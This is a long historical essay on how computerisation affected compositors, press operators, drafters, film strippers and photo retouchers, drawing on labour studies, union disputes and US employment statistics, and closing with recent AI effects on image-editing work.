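Cockburn interviewed London newspaper compositors who were retraining from the Linotype to computerised photocomposition. The Linotype had its own ninety-key layout, whereas the new equipment normally used a typewriter keyboard. The new equipment was also small and made of plastic, and the operator sat at it like a typist. According to Cockburn, these changes made a compositor feel "that he is doing 'a woman's job'", which he looked down on because the women who did such work had low pay and low status.

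Compositors who pasted up pages had exchanged hot metal for paper and glue, which Cockburn described as the materials of the kindergarten. The men had also lost their familiarity with the machinery. They were used to cars and Linotypes, but none would have dared to touch a circuit, so when the equipment broke down they sat and waited for a technician.

If typing was unskilled, the retrained typesetters no longer had a skill, but if it was skilled, so were the women who had been typing in offices for decades. Cockburn thought this dilemma explained much of the typesetters' bitterness.

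Employers could have spared typesetters some of this loss. At least one manufacturer sold the new equipment with the old Linotype layout, and the technology allowed each operator to choose a keyboard at the start of a shift. But Cockburn found that most manufacturers and employers wanted to end the use of the old layout, for political as well as economic reasons. This fits Braverman's account of employers' motives.

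The London men lost a skill and a masculine job at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their interviews which loss hurt more. Helen Zalph's interview helps because she was a woman. She told History Matters that the new system had largely destroyed printers' pride in their craft, since they no longer had to know typefaces or type sizes if the computer handled them. She also missed the old composing room, where she could stand at one end and see everyone at work. After the change, the printers worked in separate small rooms, and she no longer had the same sense of belonging to one union. One interview cannot settle how much gender mattered to the men, but hers shows that a printer could feel the loss of craft without feeling a loss of masculinity.

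Printing-press operators had a very different experience. *Masculinity and Material Culture in Technological Transitions* (Stein, 2016) uses archives and interviews with 31 people, 25 of them men, to study the New South Wales Government Printing Office in Sydney, which began moving its press operators from letterpress to offset lithography in 1977. Letterpress prints from heavy frames of raised metal type, while offset uses light metal plates. There was some union resistance, and some press operators lost their jobs, but many retrained willingly and still thought of themselves as craftsmen.

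Stein attributes this partly to similarities between the old and new presses. Offset presses were also large industrial machines, and operators still regarded particular presses as their own. Each press still needed careful setup before a print run. On a letterpress machine, this meant levelling the printing surface with scraps of tissue paper until every part printed evenly, which could take several hours. Operators could therefore build on what they already knew as they learned to run faster presses. Compositors working at typewriter keyboards could use much less of what they knew.

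The lighter work could have opened the trade to more women. The office took on its first female press apprentices in 1978, but men still dominated the pressroom when it closed in 1989, and Stein found that their craft culture worked against the few women who entered. Stein's interviews took place more than twenty years after the office closed, so some of the original anger may have faded. They are still good evidence that craft workers don't always resent a new machine that replaces the one they trained on.

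### What the New York printers minded most

Hochwald was also surprised by how well some printers adapted. In the early 1980s she interviewed 35 New York newspaper printers, whose average age was 62. They included the only three women then working in the trade at the city's newspapers. She and a historian colleague started with questionnaires and later returned for longer interviews, without formally asking management for permission.

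Hochwald found less nostalgia than she had expected from reading about deskilling. The printers missed using their old skills but were also proud of having mastered the new equipment. One man, who had worked in composing rooms for 48 years, preferred the new processes because they were cleaner and more interesting. Others were scornful of the new work. They had taken a few weeks' course with typing instructors, and one said, "Any high school girl could do my job."

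The printers worried most about losing their jobs, despite the lifetime guarantee. The oldest, who was 84, had worked on the railways during the First World War and remembered what happened to the firemen when diesel engines replaced steam. The foreman and a shop steward kept telling the printers their jobs were safe. But the contract did not guarantee the union's right to bargain in future, and Hochwald thought this was the main reason for their anxiety.

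They also had too little to do. Hochwald thought that being forced into idleness and no longer being needed was a sharper break with the past than losing their skills. The men had worked together for at least ten years with no new colleagues, and they began to quarrel over small things. One came back from sick leave to find another printer in his usual place. They argued until he shouted, "Why don't you retire and go to a home?"

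These findings support the view that displacement matters more to workers than deskilling. But they also show the limits of a job guarantee, because the printers had kept their wages and still felt that they were being phased out.

Hochwald interviewed printers who had decided to stay. Eighteen of the 35 could already have retired, but their wages were about twice what their pensions would have been. Money was not their only reason for staying. *Printers Face Automation* (Rogers and Friedman, 1980) analysed how printers who retired early differed from those who did not. Anyone who found the new work unbearable had a good reason to leave before Hochwald arrived, so her interviews may make printers as a whole look more adaptable than they were.

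### Old skills in Edinburgh

Compositors in smaller printing firms had a better chance of using what they knew. Parnell (2006), in *From Gutenberg to Gates*, followed five general printing firms in Edinburgh through the change to computers. Parnell had worked as a compositor in the 1980s, hired without an apprenticeship because the firm was introducing computerised equipment. She surveyed or interviewed managers and workers in 1991–92, and returned to the firms in 1996–97 and 2005–06.

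Parnell found that computerised typesetting had deskilled the work, but that skills people had used for years were still relevant. Workers also liked learning the new computer skills. They complained more about pressure, because they now dealt closely with customers and had far less time for each job, so they could not always produce work that met their own standards. Managers had the same problem. She found that workers and managers respected each other and saw a need to cooperate against outside pressures, which one would not expect from Braverman's account.

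Like Lewis's film strippers, the Edinburgh workers still needed knowledge to do their jobs but had lost some control over how well they could do them. Idle time in New York and a shortage of time in Edinburgh both stopped people from doing the work as they thought it should be done.

Parnell's results probably understate the harm to compositors. She followed firms rather than individuals, so she could not see what happened to people who left. Desktop publishing had already been spreading for several years when she began in 1991, and many of the compositors with the least useful skills may have gone by then. She also suspected from her own experience that Scottish printing had less conflict than its reputation suggested. However, her study covers fifteen years, so the good relations she found are hard to dismiss as short-lived.

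### From union members to professionals

In Hochwald's view, the larger change at New York's newspapers was that an individualistic idea of professionalism replaced a collective identity based on the union. She compared the printers with journalists and computer staff, who increasingly did the work that printers had lost. Computer staff felt little loyalty to any employer and moved when a better job came up. One well-paid systems analyst, a former union organiser, was delighted that management wanted to reclassify her job as managerial, because she would no longer have to pay union dues.

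The printers continued to act collectively. Some regularly took turns going home early while colleagues clocked them out. In the city's commercial print shops, where nobody was guaranteed a job for life, about 1,200 printers shared the remaining work. Those who had worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit gave up their jobs to colleagues whose benefits had run out. Working printers paid about 16 percent of their wages into a union fund, which helped raise unemployed printers' incomes to about 80 percent of a normal wage.

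The printers' collective identity disappeared mainly because employers hired different people. This makes the printers a poor guide to how workers in less organised trades will behave, since few of those workers have anything like a chapel, the printers' workplace union branch.

Newspaper workers could still organise, but they did so around other issues. During Hochwald's research, the main campaigns were about discrimination against women and the safety of computer screens. Some printers took part in the safety campaign, and one of its activists won election as head of his chapel. That campaign, which was about health rather than skill, was the closest the New York printers came to an organised protest against the new machines themselves.

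### Where the resentment went

Printers blamed their employers but seldom expected to stop them. Cockburn found that London newspaper owners presented computers as progress, while the compositors felt the owners were imposing them. A New York printer told Hochwald that the composing room had been left dark and hot until the computers came. He said of the new air conditioning, "it's not for us, it's for the machines."

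Some printers challenged their employer over the loss of their trade. At the Chicago Sun-Times, older printers with job guarantees faced transfer to sales jobs, and their union branch filed an age discrimination complaint. CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission agreed with them. The CWA, which had absorbed the ITU, was not a neutral source, but the case suggests that even printers with guaranteed jobs could have a grievance if those jobs were no longer in printing.

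The New York printers directed much of their resentment at the Newspaper Guild, the union of journalists and office staff. The printers' union, the ITU, had looked down on the younger Guild for decades, and computers were now giving printers' work to Guild members. In 1980 the two unions argued over who should lay out pages on screen. Management sided with the Guild, which claimed that this was creative work. The printers were insulted, since they had always shared responsibility for how the paper looked. They also noticed that the paper now contained more mistakes. One pointed out that a reporter had written "champaign" for "champagne". Management let the printers correct mistakes only in classified advertisements and obituaries.

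A merger might have given the two unions more bargaining power, but the ITU's executive board rejected it in 1981 and turned to the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. The Teamsters made practical sense as a partner because newspapers still depended on delivery drivers. Hochwald suggests that printers who felt reduced to women's work may also have preferred a tough, almost entirely male union to one in which about half the members were women. If so, the old defence of the craft weakened the printers again because it made it harder for them to unite with the people who were now doing their work.

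None of these studies shows that printers carried their resentment into party politics. The ITU had taken part in party conventions in the late nineteenth century, but Hochwald thought automation was making newspaper workers less political. By the 1980s, the printers she met competed most fiercely for posts in their own union chapels.

Printers had sometimes asked politicians for help, though not necessarily against machines. Early in the twentieth century, women printers at the New York Times lost their night shifts, which were the shortest and best paid, and two of them asked the union for help. Gotham Center's *Working Against Type* describes the fight that followed, in which the printers' union opposed the State Federation of Labor and governors of both parties vetoed the resulting bills. Cockburn linked craft resentment to national politics, warning that men who insisted on a right to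 superior work would "never be out of the reach of fascism". She was making a political argument, however, and offered no evidence of how the compositors voted.

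## What did computer-aided design do to drafters?

Drafters, usually called draughtsmen in Britain, began moving to computers at about the same time as newspaper compositors. Both were skilled trades with strong unions in Britain. But drafting shrank much more slowly, and drafters' disputes over computers were milder. Computer-aided design (CAD), software for making technical drawings and models, took over most of the drawing but left drafters many of the decisions.

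### From the board to the screen

A drafter turns the rough sketches and calculations of engineers or architects into drawings exact enough to build from. In *Drawing Tools*, Beames remembers starting in a drawing office in 1966, when drawings were generally 15 feet long. The office later switched to plastic pencils, which did not smudge but broke "every other line". In Pozzoni's *When I were a lad…*, a member of an architects' firm recalls lettering with stencils and scratching ink off tracing paper with razor blades, and misses the way everyone's drawings had their own style.

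The job also required technical knowledge. *Drafters*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics career guide based on 2006 figures, explains that drafters use their knowledge of standard building techniques to draw in the details of a structure. Those who draw machines may choose the number and kind of fasteners.

CAD removed most of the redrawing, lettering and copying. As Trushell explains in *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice* (1988), operators could move, rotate, mirror or resize part of a drawing on screen. A plotter then drew the finished sheet, so drafters no longer had to scratch out ink to correct a drawing. They still had to choose details and check that the parts would fit together.

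CAD programs often made the smaller design decisions and left designers only the larger ones, according to a world survey discussed in Rader and Wingert's *Computer Aided Design in Great Britain and the Federal Republic of Germany* (1981). Much of the power to decide had passed to the people who wrote the programs. CAD also let engineers and architects do some of the drawing themselves, because they could change a design on screen without sending it back to a drafter.

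Faster drawing did not always mean less work. In Canadian Consulting Engineer's *speaking out laptopblues*, an engineer complains that with CAD, clients asked for changes until the last minute and paid nothing extra. They used to stop asking after a certain point because redrawing by hand took time and cost them extra fees.

### Cooley's forecast

Mike Cooley, a draughtsman at Lucas Aerospace and a leader of the British drawing-office union TASS, had been writing about CAD since 1972. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) described CAD as a "Trojan horse" for bringing Frederick Taylor's scientific management into design offices. Taylor's methods had at first made office work more demanding, but Cooley thought it had been naive to expect office workers to escape deskilling. Once designers depended on expensive equipment, he argued, employers would want to keep it in use. The machines would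 set the pace of work, and managers would eventually divide design into routine tasks and time them.

Supporters of CAD replied that computers would do the routine work and leave people free to be creative. Cooley answered that the two couldn't be separated, because designers move back and forth between calculation and judgement. Even if one could identify the routine part, nobody could say in advance when judgement would be needed. Computers also produced results so fast that designers struggled to keep up. Cooley cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 percent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 percent in the second. The experiments probably involved unusually intense work, since few employers would have kept equipment that tired people so quickly in normal use.

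Cooley's best example was HARNESS, a building design system that only let architects arrange elements already stored in the computer. He compared this to playing with a sophisticated Lego set. Local authority architects told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years found it very hard to get normal design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills. Cooley expected some systems to gradually phase out draughtsmen.

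Cooley did not think this was inevitable. According to Lowry (2020), Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* coined the term "human-centred systems" for tools that preserve or enhance people's skills. The engineer Howard Rosenbrock had built such a tool for designing control systems. It displayed how stable a design was and how quickly it would respond. If the results were poor, the displays suggested how to improve them, but the engineer using the tool made the decisions. Rosenbrock warned that the alternative was to reduce experienced designers' knowledge to a series of simple choices that someone with less training could make.

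Like the Scandinavian typographers in the UTOPIA project, Cooley wanted skilled workers' knowledge to shape the software. By 1987, a European project with nine partners in three countries was trying to build a human-centred manufacturing system, including a CAD system designed in Denmark. But large companies had shown little interest in a similar approach to machine tools, and Cooley attributed this to politics.

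The way firms justified buying CAD suggests a more ordinary reason as well. *Implementing computer aided design in small businesses* (Clegg, 1992) reviews research by Erik Arnold and Peter Senker on British engineering firms. The main motive was to depend less on contract draughtsmen or to cope with a skills shortage in only four of 26 cases. Eight firms wanted to finish work sooner or feared for their survival. Yet firms had approved most of the systems that Arnold and Senker investigated on the grounds that they would save draughting labour, perhaps because that benefit was the easiest to quantify. A manager making that case would have struggled to argue for software whose main advantage was that it kept draughtsmen skilled.

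### What happened in the offices

Cooley forecast fourteen effects of installing a draughting system in an office. Trushell tested the forecast in two architectural practices, one in Edinburgh and one in Glasgow, and clearly confirmed only seven of the effects. The evidence on the other seven was mixed or negative.

The effects on working conditions were much as Cooley had feared. The practices introduced shifts and longer working days, prompts from the computer set the pace, and extra deadlines added to the stress. People also complained of noise and isolation. Staff numbers fell greatly. Many people expected architectural technicians' jobs, which traditionally included much of the drawing, to change as architects learned to operate the computers. The effect on creativity was less clear and depended on what each system could do.

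Trushell, a quantity surveyor who had worked with architects using CAD, set out to argue that it could benefit everyone involved in construction. He relied largely on interviews with managers, and people who saw his drafts asked him to change "crisis" to "demands" and "awkward" to "complex". His findings on stress and job losses are more convincing because neither he nor the managers had much reason to exaggerate them. However, fewer than a dozen Scottish practices had CAD in April 1988, and these early users may have been unusual.

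Other studies suggest that the effects depended heavily on managers. Rader and Wingert toured Britain in December 1979, with Cooley arranging many of their introductions. They nevertheless concluded, partly from their group's survey of 14 companies in Germany, that how each firm organised work strongly influenced what CAD did to skills. They expected CAD to destroy some extremely tedious jobs, such as drawing lines and adding up figures, but admitted that most people who called these jobs tedious had satisfying jobs themselves.

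By 1990, many firms doubted whether CAD had been worth the money. In *Management, Work Organisation and Cad*, McLoughlin (1990) used case studies to argue that many of the problems arose because managers held on to traditional ideas about organising and controlling work. He suggested that firms might need a more human-centred approach to jobs and supervision to get the full benefit of CAD. His argument gave employers a financial reason to accept Cooley's remedy, since the old methods of control were wasting an expensive investment.

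Architects used CAD in different ways too. O'Connell and Spencer (1991), in *The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice*, found that some practices treated it as a faster drawing tool, while others used it to communicate with clients or impress them. Some involved a building's future users in its design. *Computer-Aided Design, Work Organization, and the Integrated Factory* (1989), which concentrates on Australia, concludes that no single theory of how firms should organise work around CAD could cover its many types and uses.

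Many firms also made slow progress with CAD. Clegg, a consultant to British manufacturers, followed up 20 of his own CAD projects from a two-year period. Only two firms had successfully integrated CAD closely with the rest of the business. Ten had systems that worked well at a simpler level, seven were having problems and one had given up. A firm that used CAD mainly as an electronic drawing board still needed someone who could draft.

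### When more CAD meant more drafters

Salzman (1989), in *Computer-aided design*, compared the adoption of CAD with the employment of drafters in the US aerospace and car industries. Drafting employment rose as the use of CAD increased, contrary to many forecasts of job losses.

Salzman also explored why firms could not automate design completely. Software had logical limits and programming errors, and product markets kept changing. Firms also faced a trade-off between automating the design process and making innovative products. An architect using HARNESS, for example, could only rearrange stored elements, and so could not design a building that needed a new one. A company that competes by bringing out new aircraft or cars has a good reason to keep people who can work outside the software's rules. As with meatcutting, the technology was most likely to deskill workers where customers would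 accept a standard product.

The rise in employment is harder to attribute to CAD. Firms with growing order books could afford new computers and needed more drafters, and American aerospace companies had plenty of military work in the early 1980s. CAD may have helped by making each drawing cheaper. Arnold pointed out that firms with CAD could bid for more jobs and do more design work before bidding. But if they won those jobs from competitors, drafters elsewhere would have lost work, and the industry might not have employed more drafters overall.

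The Scottish practices could therefore have cut staff while other employers hired. Trushell and Salzman also studied different industries in different countries. Salzman's employment figures include drafters in firms that had not yet bought CAD, and they do not show whether the people hired were as skilled as those who left. In those figures, a drafter who spent the day copying old drawings into a computer counts the same as one who worked out how the parts of a wing fitted together. The American data are good evidence against rapid displacement in those two industries, but they cannot settle Cooley's argument about skill and control.

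### How the draughtsmen's union responded

TASS was large enough to resist. Two hundred draughtsmen founded it in 1913, and by 1968, after opening membership to other technicians, it had more than 75,000 members. In 1970 it joined the engineering workers' union as a separate section. It had published Cooley's first booklet on CAD by 1972 and a guide to negotiating over new technology by 1978, so it had more warning than many unions.

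In 1971–72, TASS members at the engineering company C.A. Parsons fought mass redundancies among technical staff. International Socialism's *The Redundancy Dispute at C.A. Parsons* (1974) calls the dispute one of the most determined battles of the time and a turning point for the union. The magazine sympathised with the workers, and the dispute was about redundancies and labour law, not CAD, but it shows that office workers in engineering were willing to fight an employer.

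Disputes over computers were more often about what employers should pay for the new work and when people should do it. Shifts were a particular concern because employers wanted to keep expensive equipment in use as much of the day as possible. AUEW-TASS set out its policy on shifts in *Shift work and the white collar worker* (1985).

A 1984 dispute at British Aerospace's Warton site was about pay and who worked at the computers. The company had trained production workers to use them, and many of them earned more than staff with several years' experience of the software. According to Socialist Standard (2023), shop-floor unions had won the higher rates through years of greater militancy. The union TASS demanded a pay adjustment, but the employers refused to discuss it until the next annual pay talks. When TASS members then stopped operating "new technology", the company suspended them. The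 union then temporarily made the suspended members officials, which allowed them to stay on site without working.

The TASS members at Warton wanted more money for using computers. New York's newspaper printers had gone on strike and won limits on the machines themselves, while the print workers who struck at Wapping lost their jobs. Drafters had less reason to fight over the technology because many employers still needed them to run it. They may also have had less power to do so, because an engineering company can often wait a few weeks for a drawing, while a newspaper loses the sales of any copies it fails to print that day.

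Warton is weak evidence for the idea that workers mainly resent losing control. The staff there were using a new skill and objected to earning less than newcomers who also had it. They may also have disliked what computers had done to their work, but a pay gap was easier to bargain over than lost independence.

### A slow decline

Drafters held about 253,000 jobs in the United States in 2006, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected that number to reach 268,000 by 2016. Instead, it had fallen 29 percent to 180,200 by 2025, according to the latest edition of the Bureau's *Drafters*, from August 2026.

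| Specialty | 2006 | 2024 | 2025 | Forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 116,000 | 110,500 | 104,100 | 109,500 |
| Mechanical | 78,000 | 42,900 | 42,100 | 39,600 |
| Electrical and electronics | 35,000 | 21,600 | 18,900 | 18,200 |
| Other | 25,000 | 17,100 | 15,200 | 14,100 |
| All drafters | 253,000 | 192,100 | 180,200 | 181,400 |

These figures begin too late to show what happened in the 1980s and 1990s, when most drafters switched from drawing boards to CAD. Almost all of them used CAD by 2006, so that switch cannot explain the later fall. Better software probably contributed, since it let engineers and architects do more of the drawing themselves. The Bureau also warned in its 2006 guide that employers could send CAD files over the internet to drafters in other countries. It added that drafters depended on industries that suffer badly in recessions, and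 a severe recession began at the end of 2007.

Mechanical drafters and electrical and electronics drafters each lost 46 percent of their jobs, compared with 10 percent for architectural and civil drafters. The decline of American manufacturing explains only part of the losses. Going by the Bureau's percentages, manufacturers cut about 25,000 drafting jobs, while architectural and engineering firms cut about 36,000.

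Pay held up better than employment. Between 2006 and 2025, median pay rose from $43,700 to $71,550 for mechanical drafters and from $41,960 to $66,150 for architectural and civil drafters, roughly keeping pace with inflation. The median for all drafters in 2025 was $68,090, about a third above the median for all American workers.

The slow decline also helps explain why drafters did not protest more. Employment fell by an average of just under 2 percent a year. The Bureau now expects about 14,400 openings a year, or 8 percent of the jobs, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If drafters left at a similar rate in the past, employers could usually have shrunk the trade by hiring fewer newcomers. Young people who never became drafters had no job to defend and no reason to join a drafters' union.

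### Building information modelling and AI

Building information modelling (BIM) lets architects, engineers, drafters and construction managers work on a shared digital model of a building. The model shows in three dimensions how the parts fit together, which drafters at the board had to work out from separate drawings. The Bureau expects CAD and BIM to reduce employment in many types of drafting, because they make drafters more productive and let engineers and architects do more of the work drafters used to do. It still forecasts 5 percent growth in employment for architectural and civil drafters, who are more involved in the early stages of design.

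The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* counts 11,900 fewer jobs across the whole trade in 2025 than its previous edition counted in 2024. That edition had forecast a loss of only 600 jobs between 2024 and 2034, about a twentieth of the one-year drop. The new edition forecasts a gain of 1,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, which is only a small change in outlook, but it starts from the lower count. The one-year drop may partly reflect how the Bureau estimates jobs. Earlier forecasts also give reason for caution. One, reproduced in *Employment Outlook for Drafters*, predicted 7 percent growth between 2016 and 2026.

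There is much less evidence on how AI is affecting drafting. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* gives mechanical drafters as an example of workers for whom AI-exposed tasks are relatively important. These are tasks that AI could either help with or take over, so their importance does not show that drafters are losing work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics began ranking occupations by AI exposure in August 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three measures of what AI could do with two based on how people use Anthropic's and Microsoft's AI systems. Most of the measures cover language and leave out image generation, and the estimates of what AI could do assume abilities from mid-2023 or earlier. The measures are therefore a poor guide to drafting, which consists largely of making drawings.

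The employment forecast has a similar weakness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and warns that its methods would probably fail if progress were much faster. Drafters had decades to adjust to CAD, and the forecast of 1 percent growth is plausible only if they have about as long to adjust to AI.

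## What happened to photo retouchers when images became digital?

Photo retouchers worked with pencils and blades, as drafters did, but retouching succeeded only if nobody noticed it. Retouchers removed freckles, slimmed waists and painted out whatever a customer did not want in the picture. Computers reached the trade around 1980. Researchers have written very little about how retouchers responded. The closest good evidence comes from film strippers, who assembled pages from negatives and moved to many of the same computer systems.

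### Pencil, knife and airbrush

Retouching is almost as old as the photographic negative. The first known case dates from 1846, when the Welsh photographer Calvert Richard Jones or an associate used India ink to blot out a friar who was spoiling a group photograph. Mental Floss' *How Photo Retouching Worked Before Photoshop* traces the trade's arrival in the United States to 1868, when a photographer hired a retoucher from Germany. Within a few years, customers in Europe and America were insisting on retouched portraits.

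The retoucher propped the negative on a sloping desk, with a mirror underneath to send light up through it. Dark areas on a negative come out light on the print, so shaving off some of the dark film with a knife made that part of the print darker. Adding pencil made it lighter, and retouchers used this to fill in wrinkles. A turpentine-based liquid helped the graphite stick, and a retoucher who drew too much could wipe it off. A slip of the knife was harder to correct, and only experienced retouchers did much cutting.

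Retouchers also painted directly on prints and then photographed the result with a copy camera, according to Gurney Journey's *Retouching Before the Digital Age* (2020). The airbrush, which an American inventor first patented in 1876, let them blend tones smoothly. Green recalls in *The Adams Retouching Machine, Charlie White III, and life before Photoshop* that in the 1970s, anyone who wanted a telephone wire removed from a picture of a building sent a print to a retoucher, who airbrushed over the wire. Even with an airbrush, this was not a simple job, because the retoucher had to reproduce whatever the wire had hidden.

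Many retouchers were women. The Royal Danish Library's *Beautified pictures*, which describes studios around 1900, includes photographs of women at their retouching boxes in Copenhagen. In 1874 the Chicago Tribune reported that good negative retouchers could easily get $18 a week. Ahmad's *Victorian "Photoshop"* compares this with the pay of a Chicago seamstress in 1877, who made at most $8.75 for a seven-day week. Men also worked as retouchers, and the article gives no separate wage for them. The newspaper was recommending photography as a profession for women, so it may have chosen a flattering figure, but even a much lower wage would have been more than the seamstress made.

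### From million-dollar systems to Photoshop

In 1979 the Israeli company Scitex launched the Response 300, a computer system for preparing colour pictures for print. It immediately outsold its two main competitors, according to *Scitex Corporation Ltd*. One of them, the German company Hell, showed its own complete system in 1980. An operator could scan a photograph, alter it on screen and combine it with other pictures. *Electronic Color Imaging* (1980), a paper about the Response 300, suggested that one system might eventually handle everything from preparing the original picture to producing the press-ready image.

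Few firms could buy a prepress system. Seybold (1988), a publishing-industry newsletter, counted the "million-dollar prepress system user" among its readers, and In-plant Impressions notes that the average print shop could not afford one. Specialist service companies therefore did the high-end colour work.

Retouchers using these systems no longer had to scrape film or mix paint to match a particular grey, but they had to learn to use a scanner and control colour by numbers. Judging whether a face or a shadow looked right mattered as much as before. These conclusions are based on what the machines could do, because there are few accounts by the people who ran them.

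Adobe's Photoshop brought similar editing to personal computers around 1990. WhatTheyThink's *40 Years of Digital Prepress* (2008) explains that newspaper and magazine publishers then took over most of the colour work from the specialist companies. Editing on screen was faster than working by hand and did not damage the original. Even so, CreativePro's *Scanning Around With Gene* compared a 1946 retouching manual with later practice and found that the reasons for retouching had hardly changed and that a steady hand was arguably still essential.

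O'Reilly's *Becoming a Professional Retoucher* gives a working retoucher's account of how the trade changed. Retouching had been very expensive because customers had few alternatives. Then anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a computer and Photoshop and start a business, and people fresh out of school could afford to work for less. Companies also became less willing to train people on the job. Many newcomers did not know how to prepare a picture for a particular kind of printing, so the retoucher often had to readjust their files. The retoucher still thought the best people in the trade had an artistic background, because they had to imagine where a shadow would fall before they began.

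Retouchers still needed much of their old skill after Photoshop, but it became harder to charge for. Anatomy Films, in a profile of the film retoucher Katherine Gillis, says many professional retouchers lost their work when photography went digital. Gillis kept retouching film but needed more income, so she trained as an emergency medical technician. Hers is only one case, and nobody seems to have counted how many retouchers lost their work.

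### Film strippers at the computer

Film strippers worked with knives and brushes too. They cut masks and lined up the layers of film at the light table so that the colours and text would print in the right places. They had to know techniques such as trapping, which makes neighbouring colours overlap slightly so that no white gap appears if the press is a little out of line.

Lewis interviewed printing workers and managers in 1995, while they were switching to computers. Three of the six firms in the study had chosen very different ways of dealing with their strippers.

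A unionized catalogue printing company with 700 workers was retraining its strippers in waves, starting with the longest-serving. The supervisor of the new department had doubts about this approach. He thought that people five or ten years from retirement would learn at their own pace, and that the department would grow faster if the company picked the most suitable workers. But he was a retrained printer himself, and he also thought it was easier to teach computers to a printer than printing to someone who knew computers.

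The second firm, with 105 workers, also had a union but had dismissed many of its strippers. Its manager hired younger people who were good with computers and put them beside a couple of experienced strippers, hoping each group would supply what the other lacked. The strippers still at the light table spent much of their time repairing pages that had come out of the computer wrong, because fixing them by hand was cheaper.

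At the third firm, a 238-person printer of card packs, managers chose ten strippers for their computer literacy and sent them to a course at a technical college. The ten felt privileged but knew some of the others resented them. They also felt they were competing with each other, and one said they were afraid of being "left behind in the dust".

The first two firms show that a union alone was not enough to save strippers' jobs. Lewis points to the catalogue printer's closer cooperation with its union and stronger commitment to existing workers, though it was also a much larger company. His interviews cannot show which policy worked best in the end, because all six firms were still changing over.

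Seniority did not make retraining easy either. Samson, the catalogue printer's stripper who missed handling film, compared it to "jumping off a cliff into a fog". For about six months he had headaches, could not sleep and woke up dreaming about the jobs he was working on. At the card-pack printer, a 50-year-old with 20 years in the trade came to work each day with a lump in the throat, but began to find the new work manageable after a couple of months.

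Others found new interest in their work. Len, who had worked at his firm for 25 years, bought his own computer and studied the manual at home for hours. He felt he had to succeed, because otherwise the company might regret having retrained its older workers. Jake, at a firm that had almost completely converted, called the move "the best thing I have ever done". His younger colleagues kept asking him questions about printing. Yet he missed seeing printed samples of his work and thought the old pride had gone.

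Lewis concluded that expert strippers had become novices again. Newcomers had once learned from older workers, and the most experienced had the highest standing. Now veterans had to start at the beginning, while people half their age already knew the software. Supervisors were vulnerable too. One admitted she could not always understand her staff and thought she needed to go back to school.

This loss of standing differs from the loss of skill that Braverman described. The strippers' knowledge was often still useful, as Jake's colleagues showed, but it no longer gave them seniority. Dave, who worked at the firm that had dismissed many strippers, expected retraining to put him at "the bottom of the heap", with his years of experience only "of supplemental help". The Sydney press operators whom Stein studied had an easier time because they could build on what they knew.

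Retouchers who moved to computers probably went through something similar, but many must have had less help. The strippers' employers paid for courses and let people work slowly while they learned. A freelance retoucher had to pay for the courses and lost income while working slowly. The strippers Lewis quotes still had their jobs, so his account leaves out the people who lost the most.

### Sending pictures abroad

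Once photographs were digital, companies could send them wherever editing was cheapest, and Bangladesh became one of the main destinations. The Daily Star's *Creating jobs, bringing home dollars*, from about 2022, reports an industry estimate of 7,000 people working at more than 100 small and medium-sized firms, plus 50,000 freelancers. The figures combine graphic design with image editing, so they do not show how many were retouchers.

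The KOW Company began in Dhaka in 2014 with three people. By the time of that article, it had more than 500 staff and processed around 25,000 photos a day. Its chief executive, Kowser Ahmed, said six months' training was enough to produce a skilled image processor, while a software developer needed more than two years. The head of another company described the work as "backend editing and corrections".

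This is close to what Babbage had recommended, with employers paying less for the parts of a craft that need less skill. It needed no new machine, because people in Dhaka could use the same software as people in London or New York. A retoucher in a rich country might keep the difficult pictures but lose the routine ones, which beginners had also used for practice. No study has measured how often that happened.

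AI is now taking over some of the routine work that went abroad. The managing director of GraphicPeople, a Dhaka studio, told The Daily Star that AI was replacing basic jobs such as background removal. According to The Daily Star's *BPO's next chapter* (2025), KOW's workforce fell from 650 to 550 in a year while its daily capacity rose from 25,000 to 40,000 images, or from about 38 images per employee to about 73. Ahmed has said that the company reached 40,000 "with the same human resource", which would make the gain per employee smaller but still large. KOW used to advertise for 25 people at a time and now hires around ten.

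### Filling in a picture on request

Photoshop's older tools mostly adjusted or copied what was already in a photograph. To remove a telephone wire, a retoucher had to find matching pieces of wall or sky and cover the wire with them. A generative model fills the gap with new content. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes an experimental editor in which the user can paint over an area and ask for a change. The model receives the whole picture, a description of the change, and an instruction to preserve the rest. Adobe's Generative Expand adds new scenery beyond the picture's original edges.

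Photoshop 2027, which Adobe announced in November 2026, goes further. Creative Bloq's *Adobe unveils Photoshop 2027 with a host of new AI features* describes a virtual light that users can drag around a scene, a removal tool that is better at removing an object's shadow and reflection along with the object, and a simpler workspace where users can type what they want. Working out where a shadow should fall was one of the skills retouchers still needed after the move to Photoshop.

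Early generative editors were worst at the precise work that makes up much of retouching. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) examined 83,000 requests from a Reddit forum where people ask others to edit their photos. About a third were requests to remove something. In blind comparisons on a sample of requests, raters preferred the human editor's version 66 percent of the time and the AI version 26 percent. The AI editors did better when a request left more room for imagination. They often changed people's faces or smoothed their skin without being asked. But the best models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones are much better.

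More recent tests suggest that choosing and checking edits is still difficult for AI. In *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five professional retouchers reviewed 600 sets of edits and picked out every usable one. A small general-purpose model produced nothing usable in 256 sets, mostly when the task was to enhance a picture or change its geometry or tone. More specialised methods produced usable edits for 175 of these. But when an AI judge picked one edit from the wider selection, its choice was usable in only 68 percent of the sets, although 86 percent contained at least one usable edit. Giving AI judges measurements and close-ups improved their choices considerably.

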